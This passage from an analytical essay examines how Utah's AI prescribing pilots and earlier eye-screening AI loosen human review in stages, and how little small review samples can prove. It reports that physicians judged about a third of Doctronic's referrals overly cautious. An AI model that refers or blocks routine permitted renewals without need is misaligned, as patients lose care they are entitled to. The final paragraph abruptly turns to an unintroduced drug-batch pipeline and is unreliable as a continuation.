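Later results vary widely between products. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested seven systems on images from nearly 24,000 US veterans. The systems detected between 51% and 86% of the cases that needed referral. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a Google system in clinical use. Experts regraded images from 4,537 of more than 600,000 screened patients and found that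 the software had caught about 97% of severe cases. Severe disease is easier to see than the moderate disease in the 2018 trial, so this rate is not directly comparable with the trial's. The Indian study shows that a company can keep measuring missed cases after deployment by regrading less than 1% of its cases.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's agreements with companies whose AI prescribes medicines provide for removing human review in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company if the agency that enforces the rule also signs the agreement.

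The first company was Doctronic, whose software renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. A patient proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The software looks for a more recent prescription in a national network, then asks about side effects, other medicines and overdue laboratory tests. It either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The original list of drugs it could renew had 192 entries and excluded controlled substances.

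A second company, Legion Health, renews only psychiatric medicines such as antidepressants. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires it to reach more than 98% agreement with physicians in the first stage and more than 99% in the next. That allows at most 4 disagreements in 250 requests, then at most 9 in 1,000.

Nolla Health's AI goes further by issuing new prescriptions. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the one-year pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and that patients with severe acne go to a doctor. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's criteria for moving to the next stage, which include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight.

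| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review before the prescription takes effect | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients, by two physicians each |
| Review of every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly |
| Continuing review | 5–10% of renewals each month | Random sample each month | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect |
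| Published pass mark | None in the original agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% agreement | 95% agreement and no serious adverse events |

Doctronic's original agreement lists what the company will measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no target the company must reach and no threshold that would return it to the previous stage. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Utah office says that missing a benchmark stops a pilot from advancing. The office can also end any agreement at any time.

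The office has since changed Doctronic's first stage to require 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can advance, rather than 250 in total. This is an improvement because, if blood thinners made up a tenth of renewals, the old rule would have let them advance after about 25 cases, and 25 cases without a serious error rule out only error rates above 11%. The office also removed two drugs, butalbital and flecainide.

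### Doctronic's first results

Doctronic launched in January 2026, and Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. The software referred the other 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious.

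A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. The second review could only raise the approval rate, because the second physician did not recheck renewals the first had approved. If the second physician would have questioned 6% of those, both would have approved only about 86% of the recommended renewals.

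Whether a system passes therefore depends on how agreement is defined. With 91% agreement, Doctronic would miss the pass marks for both Legion and Nolla. With 97%, it would meet only Nolla's. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

In *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the medical board, the State of Utah says that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is encouraging, but it also shows a problem with strict pass marks. If two competent physicians agree on 91% of cases, even an excellent system will struggle to reach 98% agreement with either of them. A company could reach 98% by choosing reviewers who rarely object or by showing them the AI's answer first, but neither would make the prescriptions safer. A better pass mark would count only disagreements that could have harmed the patient.

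Utah does collect that information. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report from about three months after launch, the Utah office said that the reported disagreements ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but the office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. Seven months into the partnership, physicians were still approving every renewal before it took effect, according to Fierce Healthcare.

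### How much 100 reviewed cases can prove

If reviewers find no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, by the sample-size formula for tests without a miss. If 10,000 patients used the system, up to about 300 could receive a seriously wrong prescription. The limit is higher if reviewers miss errors. The last column below assumes that they notice 45% of serious errors, roughly the rate for very experienced radiologists given wrong AI suggestions.

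| Cases reviewed with no serious error found | Highest likely rate if reviewers notice every error | Highest likely rate if they notice 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% |

Nolla's use of two physicians per case should help. If each notices 45% of errors and their misses are independent, together they notice about 70%, and the limit after 100 cases falls from 6.6% to 4.2%. The actual gain is probably smaller, because both physicians look at the same photographs.

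The requirement of no serious adverse events adds little assurance at this scale. If a prescription causes such an event in one of every 1,000 patients, a company has a 90% chance of seeing none in the first 100 patients and a 55% chance of seeing none in 600. A pass mark of 95% agreement is also fairly loose for 100 cases. If physicians disagreed with a system 10% of the time, it would still have about a 6% chance of passing.

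The second stage can supply much more evidence, but only if physicians review every case. Doctronic's agreement requires this for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare describes a second phase in which the company samples 10% of cases. If the company reviewed only 100 of the 1,000, it could again rule out only rates above 3%, and ten times as many patients would have received unreviewed prescriptions to produce that evidence.

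### Late and unseen harm

A physician who reviews a renewal can judge whether it looks reasonable but doesn't see what happens to the patient. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned in April that patients who keep renewing a medicine without reassessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment "for months or years". Stages of four and eight weeks are too short to reveal this kind of harm.

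Doctronic's list includes the diabetes drug metformin, which can be dangerous for patients with failing kidneys, so doctors check kidney function while patients are taking it. Early kidney disease often has no symptoms, so a patient may truthfully report that she feels well. She may also wrongly remember her last blood test as recent. The software approves the renewal based on her answers, and the physician, who sees the same answers, approves it too. Their agreement counts in the system's favour even though neither decision was based on a current test of her kidneys.

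Access to the patient's health record would make the check more independent. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require this access. The state's slides for the medical board later listed improved health record requirements and outside checks of the company's data among the changes to the pilot.

A lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety when few people would connect the harm with the prescription. Suppose one renewal in 200 causes serious harm, and people report one in ten of those cases. Among 1,000 renewals, about 5 patients would be harmed, but there is a 61% chance that the state would receive no reports. Acne treatment has a milder version of this problem. If the software mistakes another skin disease for acne, the patient may stop using the cream and never tell the company why.

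Delay also increases the number of people exposed. If a system approves 500 renewals a month and a typical harm takes six months to appear, about 3,000 patients will have received renewals before the first sign of trouble. A company could limit this by capping the number of patients in each stage until the early ones have been followed up for long enough. Utah's agreements define stages by the number of cases reviewed, and Nolla's also sets a minimum number of weeks, but a renewal pilot most needs a minimum follow-up period for each patient.

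### Fewer correct answers once review stops

When a company moves from full review to a monthly sample, it loses most of its new expert judgements of the system's decisions just as the system starts to act alone.

Suppose a system issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians review a random 10%. An update then raises the rate of serious errors from 0.5% to 2%. Even if the physicians recognise every serious error they see, they will find at least one in 87% of months after the update, compared with 39% before it, so finding a single error is weak evidence that the error rate has risen. After six months they will have found about 12 instead of the usual 3, which is convincing evidence, but by then the system will have made about 120 serious errors.

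The remaining labels may also be unrepresentative. Nolla's physicians will review every escalation and every reported side effect, which makes sense for those patients, but the AI or the patient has already recognised these cases as difficult. Errors that the AI makes confidently and nobody notices turn up only in the random sample, so a company that reviewed only escalations to cut costs would miss them.

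Feedback can also push the system toward approving more requests. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more medicines after physicians found some referrals too cautious. Those referrals make up about 9% of all requests (31% of 28%). If the software approved them all, approvals would rise from 72% to about 81% of requests, and about one approval in nine would be of a kind it had never approved in the first stage. The company would need to review those cases from the beginning, as it would a new use. The state seems aware of the temptation to reduce caution. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and says it isn't rushing to reduce it.

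A company can keep collecting expert labels without having experts check every decision. It could permanently send a random tenth of decisions to experts before they take effect, without showing the experts the AI's answers. This costs about as much as reviewing a tenth afterwards and yields the same information. It also keeps the errors that the experts find from reaching patients, but it delays one case in ten. The company could also regularly run cases with known answers through the system, as laboratories do with control samples, though this would not test how the system handles a new kind of event.

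### Whether patients should bear the risk of the test

Supporters of the pilots argue that some evidence can come only from using the systems with real patients. No stored test set can show how patients answer questions when they know no doctor is reading, or how often a pharmacist will query a prescription from an AI. Waiting can also harm patients. Doctronic's proposal says that all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, and a patient who cannot renew a prescription may stop taking her medicine.

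Eye screening provides the best evidence that autonomy can improve access. The ACCESS trial (Wolf et al., 2024) randomised 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone offered an autonomous AI examination at their diabetes clinic completed it, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor. A system that examines everyone and detects 87% of cases finds far more disease than a perfect doctor who sees 22% of the patients. The comparison would be less favourable to the AI where most patients already attend their appointments.

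Utah cannot yet make this case for prescribing. In its status report, the state office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. Patients will therefore take on the risk of unreviewed prescriptions before anyone knows how much they benefit.

Critics object to who made that choice. The medical board learned of Doctronic's pilot only after it had gone live, and called for its immediate suspension. In *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press that five AI specialists oversaw the programme, none of them a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) stressed in its reply to the board that physicians were reviewing every renewal, and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before physicians stopped reviewing renewals in advance. The state has since set up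 a working group with the board and now sends proposals to outside clinicians.

Accountability is a harder problem. Michelle Mello of Stanford University, whose commentary TechTarget cites, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient. She also warns of "scope creep", in which a company changes its tool after approval and the changes receive less scrutiny than the original. The Utah office says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name, that companies must insure themselves, and that patients keep their right to sue. But in the agreement Doctronic signed, the state promised not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided the physician had no direct contact with the patient.

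Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania does not oppose AI prescribing, but wants AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for human doctors. Doctors also learn on real patients, under supervision that loosens in stages. Utah's slides include a monitored "digital residency" among the models the state is considering. The two sides therefore agree that supervision should loosen in stages, but disagree about how much evidence a system needs before it treats its first patient unsupervised, and whether a company's agreement with one state should settle that.

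Collecting most of the first-stage evidence exposes patients to little extra risk, because a physician can still stop a bad prescription. The ethical difficulty begins in the second stage, when reviewers find errors only after the patient has the medicine. Utah's patients at least receive notice, give consent and can ask for a human. A patient who receives an injection from a hospital does not know how the manufacturer rated a deviation in that batch, and she gains little from a faster rating.

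The drug company can avoid most of this difficulty because it can hold products before shipping them, and a sterile batch often has to wait for its sterility test anyway. During the second stage, the pipeline could rate deviations, order tests and clear batches on its own, while experts rated the same deviations before anything shipped. If the experts found a problem the pipeline had missed, the company would count it as a pipeline error and hold the batch back.
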